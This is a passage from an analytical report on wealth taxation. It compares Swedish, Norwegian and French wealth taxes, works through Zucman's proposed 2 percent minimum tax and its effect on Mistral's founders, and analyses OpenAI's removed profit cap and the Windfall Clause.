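Total value added falls by 0.10 percent (2 percent × 34 percent × 15 percent), investment by 0.07 percent and employment by 0.02 percent. Jakobsen and colleagues call these effects modest. The effects are much smaller than Blandhol's estimate for Norway, which covers more than one change in the tax rules.

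The study's findings on revenue are less favourable to wealth taxes. Migration costs the state 22 cents of every extra dollar the tax would otherwise raise. Owners who stay cost it another 54 cents, more than twice as much, by saving less and by avoiding or evading the tax. If the two losses simply add up, the state keeps only about a quarter of each extra dollar.

### Why a few founders may behave differently

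The 2 percent figure is an average over tens of thousands of households. It describes people with a few million dollars much better than people with a hundred billion, and it cannot predict what a few founders, such as California's four richest men, will do.

Sweden's repeal was also a weak test of how the largest owners respond to a wealth tax, because many of them already owed little or no wealth tax on their companies and so had little reason to change their plans. Denmark is a better test because it taxed business assets in full, and only about 0.4 percent of the richest thousandth left each year. But Denmark had no fortunes like those of today's AI founders, so the study cannot show how such people would respond.

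Distance also matters. Croucher points out that leaving Sweden means leaving the country, while leaving California can mean moving across a lake. Norway offers a good test of moves within a country. In 2021 the small northern municipality of Bø cut its wealth tax rate from 0.85 percent to 0.35 percent. Iacono and Smedsvik (2023), in *Behavioral responses to wealth taxation*, found that average taxable wealth there rose by the equivalent of 66.6 percent for a cut of one percentage point. That is more than thirty times the Scandinavian migration figure, although the two are not strictly comparable, since the Bø figure measures wealth rather than people, and a tiny municipality can attract a lot of money relative to its size with little effect on the rest of the country.

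The better guide to moves between American states is probably the loss of 10 percent per point that both teams of economists assumed for Proposition 40, five times the Scandinavian figure.

Norway's experience since 2022 is another reason for caution. The yearly rate of departures rose by nearly two percentage points, about ten times what the Swedish estimate implies for a full point of tax. Some of those who left may have moved earlier than planned, or hurried to leave before the exit rules became stricter. Blandhol also studied a narrower and richer group. Even so, the spike suggests that raising taxes on the very richest can produce a far bigger reaction than repealing a tax with many exemptions.

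### When a threat is enough

The centre-right coalition's main argument for ending the Swedish tax was that it drove entrepreneurs abroad. Yet in the years before the repeal, slightly more wealthy people moved to Sweden than left it. Those who left took about 0.09 percent of the country's taxable wealth with them. By these figures, the threat of departure affected Swedish law much more than actual departures affected the tax base.

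A reasonable objection is that departures may have been rare because governments had already given the largest owners what they wanted. Some famous owners had also left long before the study began. Bengt Westerberg, a former leader of Sweden's Liberal Party, argued in parliament that the owners of IKEA, the packaging company Tetra Pak and H&M had all moved abroad. Owners can also move their wealth abroad without leaving themselves. Critics blamed the tax for driving money into offshore accounts, and evasion was common among the richest. So the Swedish politicians had some reason to worry, though they seem to have generalised from a few memorable cases.

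A threat to leave can also succeed when everyone thinks the owner will probably stay. Suppose an owner would owe *T* in wealth tax and brings in *R* in other taxes, personally and through the company. A government that exempts the owner from the wealth tax collects *R*. If it refuses, and the owner leaves with probability *p*, taking all this tax revenue away, it collects (1 − *p*)(*T* + *R*) on average. The exemption raises more money whenever *p* is greater than *T* ÷ (*T* + *R*).

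With 100 million kronor of wealth tax and 400 million of other taxes at stake, that threshold is 20 percent. A finance minister who sees a 25 percent chance that the owner will leave can therefore expect more revenue on average by granting the exemption, even though the owner would probably have stayed. The threshold falls as the company's other contributions rise, so a less believable threat is enough to justify an exemption.

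Owners have an interest in making *R* look large. In the Swedish data, an owner's companies still paid about half as much tax after the owner emigrated. If the same is true of all the other taxes in the example, the threshold rises from 20 percent to 33 percent. A legislature also normally has to exempt everyone in the same position as the owner threatening to leave, including owners who would never have left, so the formula understates the cost of giving in.

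Swiss voters faced similar threats in November 2025, when they rejected a 50 percent tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs. Business owners had publicly warned that they would leave. About 78 percent voted no, a margin too large for the threats alone to explain. The tax could have forced some families to sell their companies, which is a serious objection even if nobody moves.

Norway's government had stronger reasons than Sweden's to resist owners' threats to leave, and it kept the tax even when some of them did leave. Its tax had few exemptions and raised 0.6 percent of national output, which would have been hard to replace because a fiscal rule limits how much oil wealth the state can spend each year. By 2006, exemptions had reduced the revenue from Sweden's tax to about a quarter of that share. Each concession to owners who might leave made the remaining tax less fair and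 reduced the revenue the state would lose by abolishing it.

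## France's proposed 2 percent tax and the case of Mistral's founders

Like Sweden's exemption for main owners, the French exemption of 1981 kept most of the largest fortunes out of a wealth tax. Gabriel Zucman designed his French proposal to include those fortunes. Anyone with net wealth above €100 million would have to pay at least 2 percent of it each year in total personal taxes, and company shares would count in full toward that wealth. The rule would cover about 1,800 households.

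### How the minimum works

The tax tops up what a household already pays to 2 percent of its net wealth. A household with net wealth *W* that has paid *T* in income tax and other personal taxes owes 0.02 × *W* − *T*, or nothing if that is negative. The trade union confederation CGT's *Mémo éco n°152* (2025) gives the example of a person with €500 million, whose minimum is €10 million. If that person has already paid €5 million, they owe another €5 million, and if they have already paid €10 million, they owe nothing more.

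Very rich owners often pay little tax because they control how much taxable income they have. According to a June 2025 report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, they can forgo dividends or keep the money in a holding company, where it is taxed more lightly. In 2023, economists at the Institut des politiques publiques in Paris estimated that total taxes, including corporate tax, were 46 percent of income for the richest 0.1 percent of households but 26 percent for the richest 75 households.

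Supporters expect the tax to raise between €15 billion and €25 billion a year, according to MoneyVox's *Budget 2027* (2026). It would do less to limit power, because France's 500 largest fortunes have grown by about 10 percent a year since 1996 and would still have grown by about 8 percent a year with the tax.

### The wealth tax that France repealed in 2017

France has repealed a wealth tax twice. A conservative government abolished the 1981 tax in 1986, and the Socialists brought it back after winning the 1988 elections. Emmanuel Macron promised to end the restored tax in his 2017 presidential campaign, and that December parliament replaced it with a tax on real estate wealth alone, starting in January 2018. The old tax raised about €4.2 billion from about 358,000 households in its last year. The new one raised about €1.3 billion in its first year.

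Macron argued that the tax drove business owners abroad and discouraged investment. A government-appointed committee evaluating the change found that fewer rich taxpayers left afterwards, though the numbers were small. It could not show that companies had invested more. The "yellow vest" protesters of 2018 unsuccessfully demanded the tax's return.

The repeal is weak evidence that billionaires can overturn a tax they dislike, because Macron told voters what he would do and most billionaires' main shareholdings were exempt anyway. That exemption, a gap in the 1981 law, later became an argument against Zucman's plan. When the plan reached a vote in October 2025, the government objected that France had never taxed business assets, according to Bloomberg's *French Lawmakers Reject Wealth Tax Proposals for Budget* (2025).

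### One vote won and two lost

The National Assembly, the lower house, passed the tax on February 20, 2025, by 116 votes to 39. The Ecologists had introduced the bill on the one day a year when they control the agenda. Most of the governing parties' deputies stayed away and the far-right National Rally abstained, so just over a quarter of the 577 deputies voted for or against. The Senate, where the right and centre have a majority, rejected the bill on June 12 by 188 votes to 129.

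The left proposed the tax again as an amendment to the 2026 budget, but deputies rejected the amendment by 228 votes to 172 on October 31, according to the Assemblée nationale. The tax received 56 more votes than when it passed in February, so the February result is a poor measure of its support in the chamber. Deputies also rejected a Socialist compromise, a 3 percent minimum tax on fortunes above €10 million that exempted family firms and "innovative" ones.

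The government offered a tax on holding companies instead. It would have charged 2 percent on assets that a holding company did not use for business, and was first estimated to raise up to €1 billion. In the record of the debate, the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du vendredi 31 octobre 2025* (2025), the left-wing deputy Damien Maudet complained that the exceptions ran to four pages and that owners would pay almost nothing. He was close to right. By the time the budget became law in early 2026, Parliament had raised the rate to 20 percent but limited the tax to luxuries such as yachts, racehorses and wine.

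### Why a popular tax did not become law

In September 2025 the polling company Ifop found that 86 percent of French people supported the Zucman tax, including majorities of every main party's supporters. The Socialist Party commissioned the poll, and people answering a single question do not hear the arguments against the tax. Still, support could fall far and remain a majority.

French voters had no way to enact the 2 percent tax directly. A citizens' referendum needs the backing of a fifth of the members of parliament and a tenth of all voters. In 2022 the Constitutional Council, which rules on whether laws are constitutional, refused to allow this procedure for a windfall tax on large companies. It reasoned that a measure that only raises revenue is not a reform of economic policy.

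The decision was therefore up to the deputies. The left held only about a third of the seats, so it needed votes from the centre, the conservative Republicans or the National Rally. Attac (2026), a left-wing campaign group, accused the National Rally of voting with the centre to stop the tax. Many National Rally voters liked the tax, but few had chosen the party for its views on taxing billionaires.

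The tax's supporters in parliament also had other priorities. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu had no majority and needed the Socialists not to bring down his government. He won them over by suspending an unpopular rise in the pension age, and then offered to drop a planned freeze on pensions and benefits. Millions of people would have noticed that freeze, but hardly anyone would have personally noticed whether Bernard Arnault paid more tax.

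Winning the October vote would not have been enough to enact the tax. The Assembly later rejected the whole revenue half of the budget, with 404 votes against, so the government's original text went to the Senate without the deputies' changes, according to GAC Group's *2026 Finance Bill*. Lecornu finally used Article 49-3 of the constitution, which lets a government choose which amendments to keep and pass a budget without a vote, unless deputies vote the government out.

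#### What rich opponents did

Arnault, who controls the luxury group LVMH, called Zucman a far-left activist in *The Sunday Times* in September 2025 and said the plan amounted to a wish to destroy the French economy. The magazine *Challenges* put the Arnault family's fortune at about €117 billion that year, so the minimum tax would be about €2.3 billion a year. The main employers' federation, Medef, planned a mass rally of business owners in a Paris arena against higher taxes, but postponed it when the government fell.

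Arnault could not have copied Sergey Brin's campaign in California, because French law bans companies from giving money to political parties and caps each person's donations to them at €7,500 a year. But several of the people who would owe the tax legally own newspapers or broadcasters. Arnault's LVMH owns *Les Echos* and *Le Parisien*, the Dassault family owns *Le Figaro*, the shipping magnate Rodolphe Saadé owns the news channel BFM TV, and Vincent Bolloré's family controls its rival CNews.

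These holdings evidently did not turn the public against the tax, but they may have mattered less directly. The economist Julia Cagé and colleagues found that channels gave far more airtime to far-right guests after Bolloré took them over, and the far right's votes helped defeat the tax. But the National Rally had been growing for decades before those takeovers, and nobody seems to have measured how many of its seats it owes to television.

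#### Doubts on the merits

Deputies also had serious reasons to vote no. The budget minister, Amélie de Montchalin, said the tax would drive wealthy people abroad and make French business less competitive, according to The European Conservative's *French Lawmakers Vote Against ‘Zucman Tax’*. She was probably exaggerating the first point. BSI Economics' *The Zucman Tax* concludes that departures would have little effect on the economy as a whole.

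The Institut de l'entreprise (2026), a business-funded think tank, is much more pessimistic. It argues that Zucman counts corporate tax as a tax on shareholders when he measures how little they pay, so he should also deduct it from what they owe. That change alone would cut the yearly revenue from €24 billion to about €5.5 billion. The argument has some force, but it supports a different tax, since the proposal sets a minimum for personal taxes. The institute also forecasts that the tax would shrink output by 1.3 to 1.8 percent and so lose the state money overall, but this forecast depends on much less certain assumptions about how investors would react.

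The paper's most useful finding is that three families hold 45 percent of the wealth the tax would cover. Movements in the main French share index explain 80 percent of the swings in revenue. In 2009 alone, revenue would have fallen by nearly 40 percent.

In *Avec l'impôt sur les ultrariches, la France peut montrer la voie*, Acemoglu (2025) and six other Nobel laureates in economics supported the tax. Philippe Aghion, who won the prize that October, opposed it. Most of the parties that voted the proposal down had either abolished the old wealth tax eight years earlier or opposed it for decades. Those existing views are enough to explain their votes, although rich supporters may have helped to form them long before 2025.

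### The bill for Mistral's founders

Opponents' favourite example was Mistral, France's leading developer of AI models, which had almost no profits. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded the company in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The press estimated that each founder owned about 8 percent, so each was now worth over €900 million, nearly all of it in unlisted shares.

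Il Foglio's *Mistral AI is growing in France* (2026) reports that the company's value has since doubled and describes Mistral as Aghion's main example of the damage the tax could do. The table shows what the founders would owe under the proposed tax, ignoring other taxes and any later reduction in their percentage ownership.

| | At €11.7 billion | At twice that value |
|---|---|---|
| One founder's 8 percent | €936 million | €1.87 billion |
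| Minimum tax, per year | €18.7 million | €37 million |
| All three founders, per year | €56 million | €112 million |

An ordinary salary would not cover a bill like that, and a company that is losing money has no profits to pay out, so a founder would have to sell shares. Selling shares triggers capital gains tax, but that tax counts towards the 2 percent minimum if both fall in the same year. A founder who sold €18.7 million of shares could therefore pay both taxes out of the proceeds, unlike a Norwegian owner, who pays wealth tax out of dividends that have already been taxed.

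The founder would sell 2 percent of their holding each year, so an 8 percent stake would shrink to about 6.5 percent after ten years. The investors in the September round received about 14.5 percent of the company, which reduced the founders' percentage as much as nearly eight years of the tax would.

This comparison only partly answers the claim that the tax would make founders lose control of their company. Mistral received €1.7 billion for the shares it issued in September, but it would receive nothing from the tax. Founders would also pay real money on a valuation that might not last. If Mistral collapsed after two years, each founder would have paid €37 million in tax on a fortune they never had the chance to spend.

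Il Foglio suggests that Mistral might not have doubled its value if Mensch had been forced to sell shares. That is doubtful, because selling existing shares takes no cash out of the business. The greater danger is that ambitious people would start their companies abroad, and nobody can observe which companies France would otherwise have had.

Opponents of the French tax used Mistral's founders as an example, much as opponents of the American estate tax had used farmers. Unlike the farmers, Mistral's founders would have owed the tax. Supporters estimate that only a few dozen of the 1,800 households subject to it would have had trouble finding the cash to pay.

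### Paying in shares, paying later or not paying

Zucman's answer was to let founders pay in shares. The state would take 2 percent of the holding and sell it, first to employees and then to other French investors, and would forbid resale to people living abroad. This removes most of the valuation problem, since the state can take 2 percent of the shares without knowing what they are worth. It would still need a value to decide whether someone was above €100 million and to subtract the other taxes they had paid. Paying in shares also means that founders lose no cash if the company fails.

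If founders paid the tax in shares, the state would become a shareholder. Investors usually have a say over who may own a private company's shares, and foreign investors might object to the state. If the state sold the shares but was barred from selling to foreigners, it would get a lower price, because France has few large technology investors. If it kept them, it would own about 4.4 percent of Mistral after ten years from the three founders alone. Giving the state non-voting shares would ease investors' concerns, but the founders would then keep all their voting power.

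In *La proposition Zucman de « Taxe Mistral »*, Guyot and Vranceanu (2025) called Zucman's attempts to adapt the tax to start-ups opportunistic and unjust.

Deferral would let founders postpone the tax until they sold their shares or the company went public. If the debt were a fixed sum, founders could owe tax on a fortune they had since lost. A debt set as a percentage of the shares would fall with their value, and after ten years it would reach about 18 percent of the holding. Deferral also rewards owners for never selling, as Norway found with its exit tax. And it builds up a large debt that a friendly future government could cancel, which would give a founder who owed €500 million a strong reason to help elect such a government.

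As a compromise, the Socialists proposed an exemption, which is the simplest reply and the most damaging to the tax. The table compares an heir and a founder who each start with €1 billion and pay no other taxes. The heir's shares rise by 6 percent a year and the founder's by 50 percent.

| | Wealth after five years | Minimum tax paid |
|---|---|---|
| Heir, taxed | €1.21 billion | €115 million |
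| Founder, exempt as a young company | €7.59 billion | Nothing |
| Founder, taxed | €6.86 billion | €374 million |

The exemption spares the only fortune in the table that is growing fast. An exemption for a company's first ten years would have covered Anthropic until 2031, although each of its founders already has about $20 billion. The last row is also a problem for supporters of the tax, because the founder who pays it still ends up almost seven times richer.

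Timbeau (2026), in *Why and How Should the Richest Be Taxed?*, argues that owners have a reason to avoid funding rounds and stock market listings if these determine the tax. AI developers would find funding rounds harder to avoid than most companies would, since they need outside money to pay for computing. Timbeau would instead tax all gains when owners sell shares, give them away or leave them to heirs. That would solve the cash problem, but a founder who kept the shares could control the company for forty years without paying the tax.

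### The Constitutional Council's limits

Even if parliament passed the tax, the Constitutional Council might strike it down. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which is part of French constitutional law, requires citizens to share taxes according to their means. The Council interprets this as a ban on confiscatory taxes, and usually judges a person's means by income.

In August 2012 the Council accepted a one-time charge on large fortunes. But it warned that parliament could not bring back a permanent wealth tax with rates like the old ones, which had reached 1.8 percent, without a cap or an equivalent. Parliament then capped combined wealth and income tax at 75 percent of a person's income. That December the Council struck down a rule that counted profits kept inside holding companies as the owner's income, because the owner had not received them.

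A cap like that would remove nearly all of the Zucman tax. A founder with a €300,000 salary and €936 million in shares would owe €18.7 million without a cap, but at most €225,000 in total with one. Zucman therefore proposed no cap, and the Council might well have struck down the tax for that reason.

Supporters can argue that a billionaire who controls a holding company chooses to have a low income, so the Council should look at what he could pay himself. This argument is good for Arnault, whose companies make large profits, but poor for Mensch, who has no dividends to take. Exempting start-ups or letting their founders pay in shares might therefore help the tax in court as well as in parliament, though an exemption would leave out some of the newest fortunes.

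Parliament could also amend the constitution, but both houses would first have to approve the same text, which gives the Senate a veto.

### The 2027 presidential campaign

The tax now comes up regularly in the autumn budget debate. Deputies rejected it again on October 16, 2026, in a session full of insults that already looked ahead to the spring's presidential election, according to Boursorama's *Budget* (2026). Philippe Juvin, the Republican who reports on the budget for the Assembly, cited the constitutional risk of taxing unrealised gains and assets that are hard to sell. On November 4 the Assembly rejected the revenue half of the budget by 458 votes to none, so any amendment adding the tax would have been lost anyway (Chauvin, *Rejet historique à l'Assemblée*, 2026). *Budget 2027* (Jacquot, 2026) reports that the Senate also rejected the tax again on November 24.

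In November, Zucman and about a hundred other public figures signed a manifesto "against the international oligarchy" that proposes a one-time tax of, for example, 25 percent on fortunes above €100 million, on top of the yearly minimum. MoneyVox's *Impôt de régularisation pour les ultra-riches* (2026) puts the French revenue at about €250 billion, or 8 percent of national output. The new budget minister, David Amiel, replied that Zucman's tax would flatten companies like Mistral. That warning is much more plausible at 25 percent than at 2, since each Mistral founder would owe €234 million even at the 2025 valuation. The richest families would also have more reason to fight the one-time tax, because they would owe more than ten times as much as under one year of the minimum.

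Marine Le Pen, the National Rally's candidate, opposes the tax. On the radio station RTL, Zucman accused her of siding with the oligarchs (*Marine Le Pen est du côté des oligarques*, 2026). Candidates on the left want to tax large fortunes more. If one of them won in 2027 and gained a majority in the Assembly at new elections, the Senate could delay an ordinary tax law but not stop it, because a government can ask the Assembly to decide alone. The Constitutional Council would then have the last word.

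## OpenAI's profit cap: an early limit that was later removed

Zucman's tax would have applied to shares that Mistral's founders already owned. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, instead capped its investors' returns in 2019, before they had earned any. The cap was a private agreement rather than a tax, and it limited what people could earn from one company, not what they could own. It is still a useful test of whether a limit lasts when the people it affects accept it early. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when the company was worth about $500 billion.

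### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits everyone. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Employees' returns were also capped, and later investors would each negotiate their own caps, which the company expected to be lower. Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so the 100-fold limit did not apply to it.

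An investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out at the time. Suppose the $10 million bought 1 percent of the company, and later share sales reduced the stake to 0.5 percent. The table treats the company's whole value as money paid out to its owners. The $852 billion valuation comes from *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026).

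| Value of OpenAI | The investor's 0.5 percent | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $2.5 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $852 billion (June 2026) | $4.26 billion | $1 billion | $3.26 billion |
| $5 trillion | $25 billion | $1 billion | $24 billion |

At the 2026 valuation, the cap would have taken 77 percent of this investor's stake, while Proposition 40 would have taken 5 percent of a billionaire's fortune. But the cap would have taken nothing until OpenAI was worth $200 billion, which must have seemed very unlikely for a laboratory with about 100 employees.

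Later investors were much closer to their limits. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the cap was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, or about seven times its money, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). In October 2025 its new stake was worth about $135 billion. If $92 billion was roughly the most the old terms allowed, the cap would already have cost Microsoft more than $40 billion. (The internal documents describe the figure as a target, so this is only a guess at the cap.)

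### How OpenAI loosened the cap and then removed it

From the start, OpenAI had reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". The first reported change was a rule that would raise the cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. Ten such increases would raise a cap of 100 times to about 620 times, and the investor in the table could then keep the entire $4.26 billion. This is an example of hollowing out in a private contract. The limit would have stayed in force but affected only investments that grew faster than 20 percent a year for a long time.

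In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI promised investors including Thrive Capital and the Japanese group SoftBank that it would reorganise. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in May 2025 that it planned to do this by replacing the investors' profit-sharing units with ordinary stock and removing the caps. SoftBank had a great deal of leverage because the last $22.5 billion of its investment depended on OpenAI completing the change, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

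The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop the plan, because they supervise charities in their states. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, when OpenAI was planning to end both the profit caps and the nonprofit's control of the business.

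Opposition grew in the spring of 2025. On April 9, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. Two weeks later, more than 30 experts, including nine former employees, asked both attorneys general to intervene (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the coalition had serious misconceptions about OpenAI's charitable purpose.

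On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, an article in a newsletter critical of the restructuring, reports that the media and public saw the announcement as a huge victory for the plan's opponents. But OpenAI still intended to remove the caps. It gave some ground on control but none on the caps, which suggests that unlimited returns mattered to its investors in their own right.

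#### Talk of leaving California

While the reviews continued, OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the plan, the *Wall Street Journal* reported (summarised in The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move. Altman later said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

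Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the possibility of OpenAI leaving California influenced Attorney General Rob Bonta, but the first term of his *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is that the company will keep its headquarters in the state. This guarantee is weak because it is subject to the directors' other duties and OpenAI can move after giving 21 days' notice.

#### What the attorneys general secured

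Both attorneys general decided in October 2025 not to object. In return, the nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint and remove the directors of the new company, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of an AI model. California can take disputes over its agreement to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

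None of these conditions limits what investors can earn. They also depend heavily on a few people, because all but one of the nonprofit's directors initially sat on the company's board.

### What the nonprofit received for the cap

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it also holds a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later, which pays off if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation therefore gave up its claim on everything above the caps in exchange for a smaller share of the whole company.

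Whether that was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If the investors' and employees' caps totaled *C*, the old arrangement would have left the nonprofit *V* − *C* from a total payout of *V*, or nothing if *V* was less than *C*. The new stake is worth 0.26 × *V*. The two are equal when *V* = *C* ÷ 0.74. Outsiders do not know *C*. The table assumes it is $1 trillion and leaves out the warrant and any dilution of the 26 percent stake from future share sales.

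| Total paid out to owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the foundation is better off with ordinary shares at any value OpenAI has reached so far. But if the caps came to only $300 billion, it would be much worse off at $852 billion, with about $222 billion in shares instead of the $552 billion it would have had under the caps. The warrant makes up part of the difference in the most successful cases. A person involved in the talks told *The Information* that at a $5 trillion valuation, the warrant could bring the foundation shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which would still leave it far short of $4 trillion.

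OpenAI designed the cap for extreme outcomes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that most of the money OpenAI might make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. He is right that the nonprofit lost the most in those futures, but "theft" is a strong word for an exchange that left it with $130 billion and more money in less extreme cases.

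The foundation has spent little of its new wealth so far. A tax filing valued its holdings, including rights to further shares, at $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes *The New York Times*. It gave away about $41 million that year. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months before December 2026. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor, the board's chair, announced an initial $25 billion commitment to medical research and protection against AI's risks. Private foundations must generally pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, but the OpenAI Foundation does not count as one, so it can spend more slowly.

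### Whether OpenAI needed to remove it

Altman argued that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This argument is only partly convincing. If competition makes enormous profits less likely, the cap costs investors less, so they have less reason to want it removed. But competition does make it harder to raise money with a cap, because an investor choosing between OpenAI and a rival with no cap will prefer the rival or ask OpenAI for a lower price.

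The economist Luigi Zingales replied that limiting investors to 100 times their investment does not really restrict a company's ability to raise funds. That is true of the first investors, who had already put their money in, but less true of someone buying shares in 2025. With a cap of five times, an investor who bought in at a valuation of $500 billion would stop gaining at around $2.5 trillion, a valuation many buyers presumably hoped OpenAI would reach.

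OpenAI also told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because of its nonprofit governance. But OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge and still got SoftBank's money, so at least one very large investor accepted nonprofit control.

Obsolete argues that OpenAI's profit cap mattered only if the company did extremely well, so it was worth fighting over only once investors saw a real chance of that. Microsoft's numbers support this argument.

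The critics' best legal argument was that some of the directors who agreed to the exchange had possible conflicts of interest. The nonprofit held the right to the excess, and its directors voted unanimously to give it up. They had independent financial advisers, and Jennings hired her own. But Altman was one of the directors, and others ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or could benefit from its growth. *The OpenAI Files*, a collection published by watchdog groups in June 2025, argued that the public was losing something it was owed. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, one of those groups, said the old structure created "a fiduciary duty to humanity", according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025). The public had no vote on the change, and the two officials who could have sued on its behalf negotiated instead.

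No court has decided whether the restructuring was lawful. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo it, but a jury found in May 2026 that he had filed too late. The judge then dismissed his claims, including the one for breach of charitable trust (Fortune, 2026). The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity (The Decoder, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal. Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public. Bringing back the cap would be much harder once the public owns shares bought on the promise of unlimited returns.

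### The Windfall Clause and the founders' pledges

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a broader early promise. AI companies would sign a contract to give away part of any profits that were extreme relative to world economic output. In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on yearly profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent of world output, and half of anything higher. With world output at roughly $115 trillion, a company with a yearly profit of $100 billion would owe nothing, and one with a yearly profit of $2 trillion would owe about $180 billion.

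O'Keefe and his co-authors thought companies might agree because few expect such profits, while the promise would earn goodwill immediately. They wanted a binding contract so that a company could not change its mind after succeeding. But OpenAI's cap was also binding, and it ended because the party entitled to the money released the investors from it. A windfall contract would need a recipient that is independent of the company and cannot give up the claim.

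Founders' pledges, such as the 80 percent promised by Anthropic's co-founders, are easier to make and to break. Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have all signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. Both pledges are moral commitments, and neither names a recipient who could sue to enforce it. A founder who wants to be bound can transfer shares to a charity now, because a completed gift is generally irrevocable.

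| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Who can cancel it | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | The nonprofit's board, or an attorney general | The board and investors, if no attorney general stops them | No known payment before its removal |
| Windfall Clause | Whoever the contract gives the right to sue | The parties to the contract | Nothing, since no leading AI company is known to have signed |
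| Anthropic founders' pledge | Nobody | Each founder | No public total |

A founder who fulfills a pledge may still hold the power that worries supporters of a wealth tax. Anthropic's founders, for example, would still have their special voting share. The OpenAI Foundation's directors don't own its $167 billion, but it gives them great influence over medical research and AI policy.

### What would be different about a tax

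OpenAI's investors accepted the cap when none of them was close to reaching it, which was also when its terms were strictest. Pressure to remove it rose as the cost became more immediate, and it was removed at about the time it would have started to cost the largest investor billions. The early agreement delayed the conflict by six years but did not prevent it. A single company cannot prove a general rule, and OpenAI's need for money would have given investors leverage over any term they disliked.

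A legislature that taxed AI fortunes would have several advantages over OpenAI's board. It could tax every company's owners at once, so no developer could complain that its rivals had no limit. Repeal would need a public vote by legislators or citizens, whereas OpenAI's directors could agree among themselves to end the cap. A government can also collect from unwilling taxpayers, and it does not usually need their consent to raise more money. Those taxpayers could still threaten to relocate, which is the nearest equivalent to SoftBank's condition.

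Another weakness of the cap, which a tax could avoid, was that nobody yet depended on money from it. The nonprofit had only about $14 million at the beginning of 2025, so no school, clinic or group of patients lost funding when the cap ended. Washington State's capital gains tax, by contrast, was already paying for schools and childcare when voters refused to repeal it. A wealth tax with a threshold so high that it raised nothing for its first six years would have no beneficiaries to defend it.

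## Whether the tax must come before the fortunes grow

OpenAI's profit cap suggests that legislatures should tax large fortunes before they exist, while few people have a reason to object. It also suggests that an early limit is easy to remove, because nobody depends on it yet.

### How the cases compare

The last column of the table is a judgement, and several of the entries are close calls.

| Case | Fortunes affected | How opponents fought it | Who decided | Result | Best explanation |
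|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income tax, 1894–95 | Incomes above $4,000 | Lawsuit | Supreme Court | Struck down, restored in 1913 | Rules |
| US estate tax since 2001 | 18 families hoping to save $71.6 billion | Lobbying and trusts | Congress | Weakened but not repealed | Money, against a tax many people already disliked |
| Sweden, 1997–2007 | Owners of large companies | Threats to leave | Parliament | Largest owners exempted, tax later abolished | Fear of departures, then the poor merits of what was left |
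| Norway since 2022 | Best-known emigrant had $1.8 billion | Emigration | Parliament | Tax kept, exit tax tightened | Merits, since the revenue was hard to replace |
| Illinois, 2020 | Main opponent earned about $1.7 billion a year | Ballot campaign | Voters | Rejected | Merits, with equal money on both sides |
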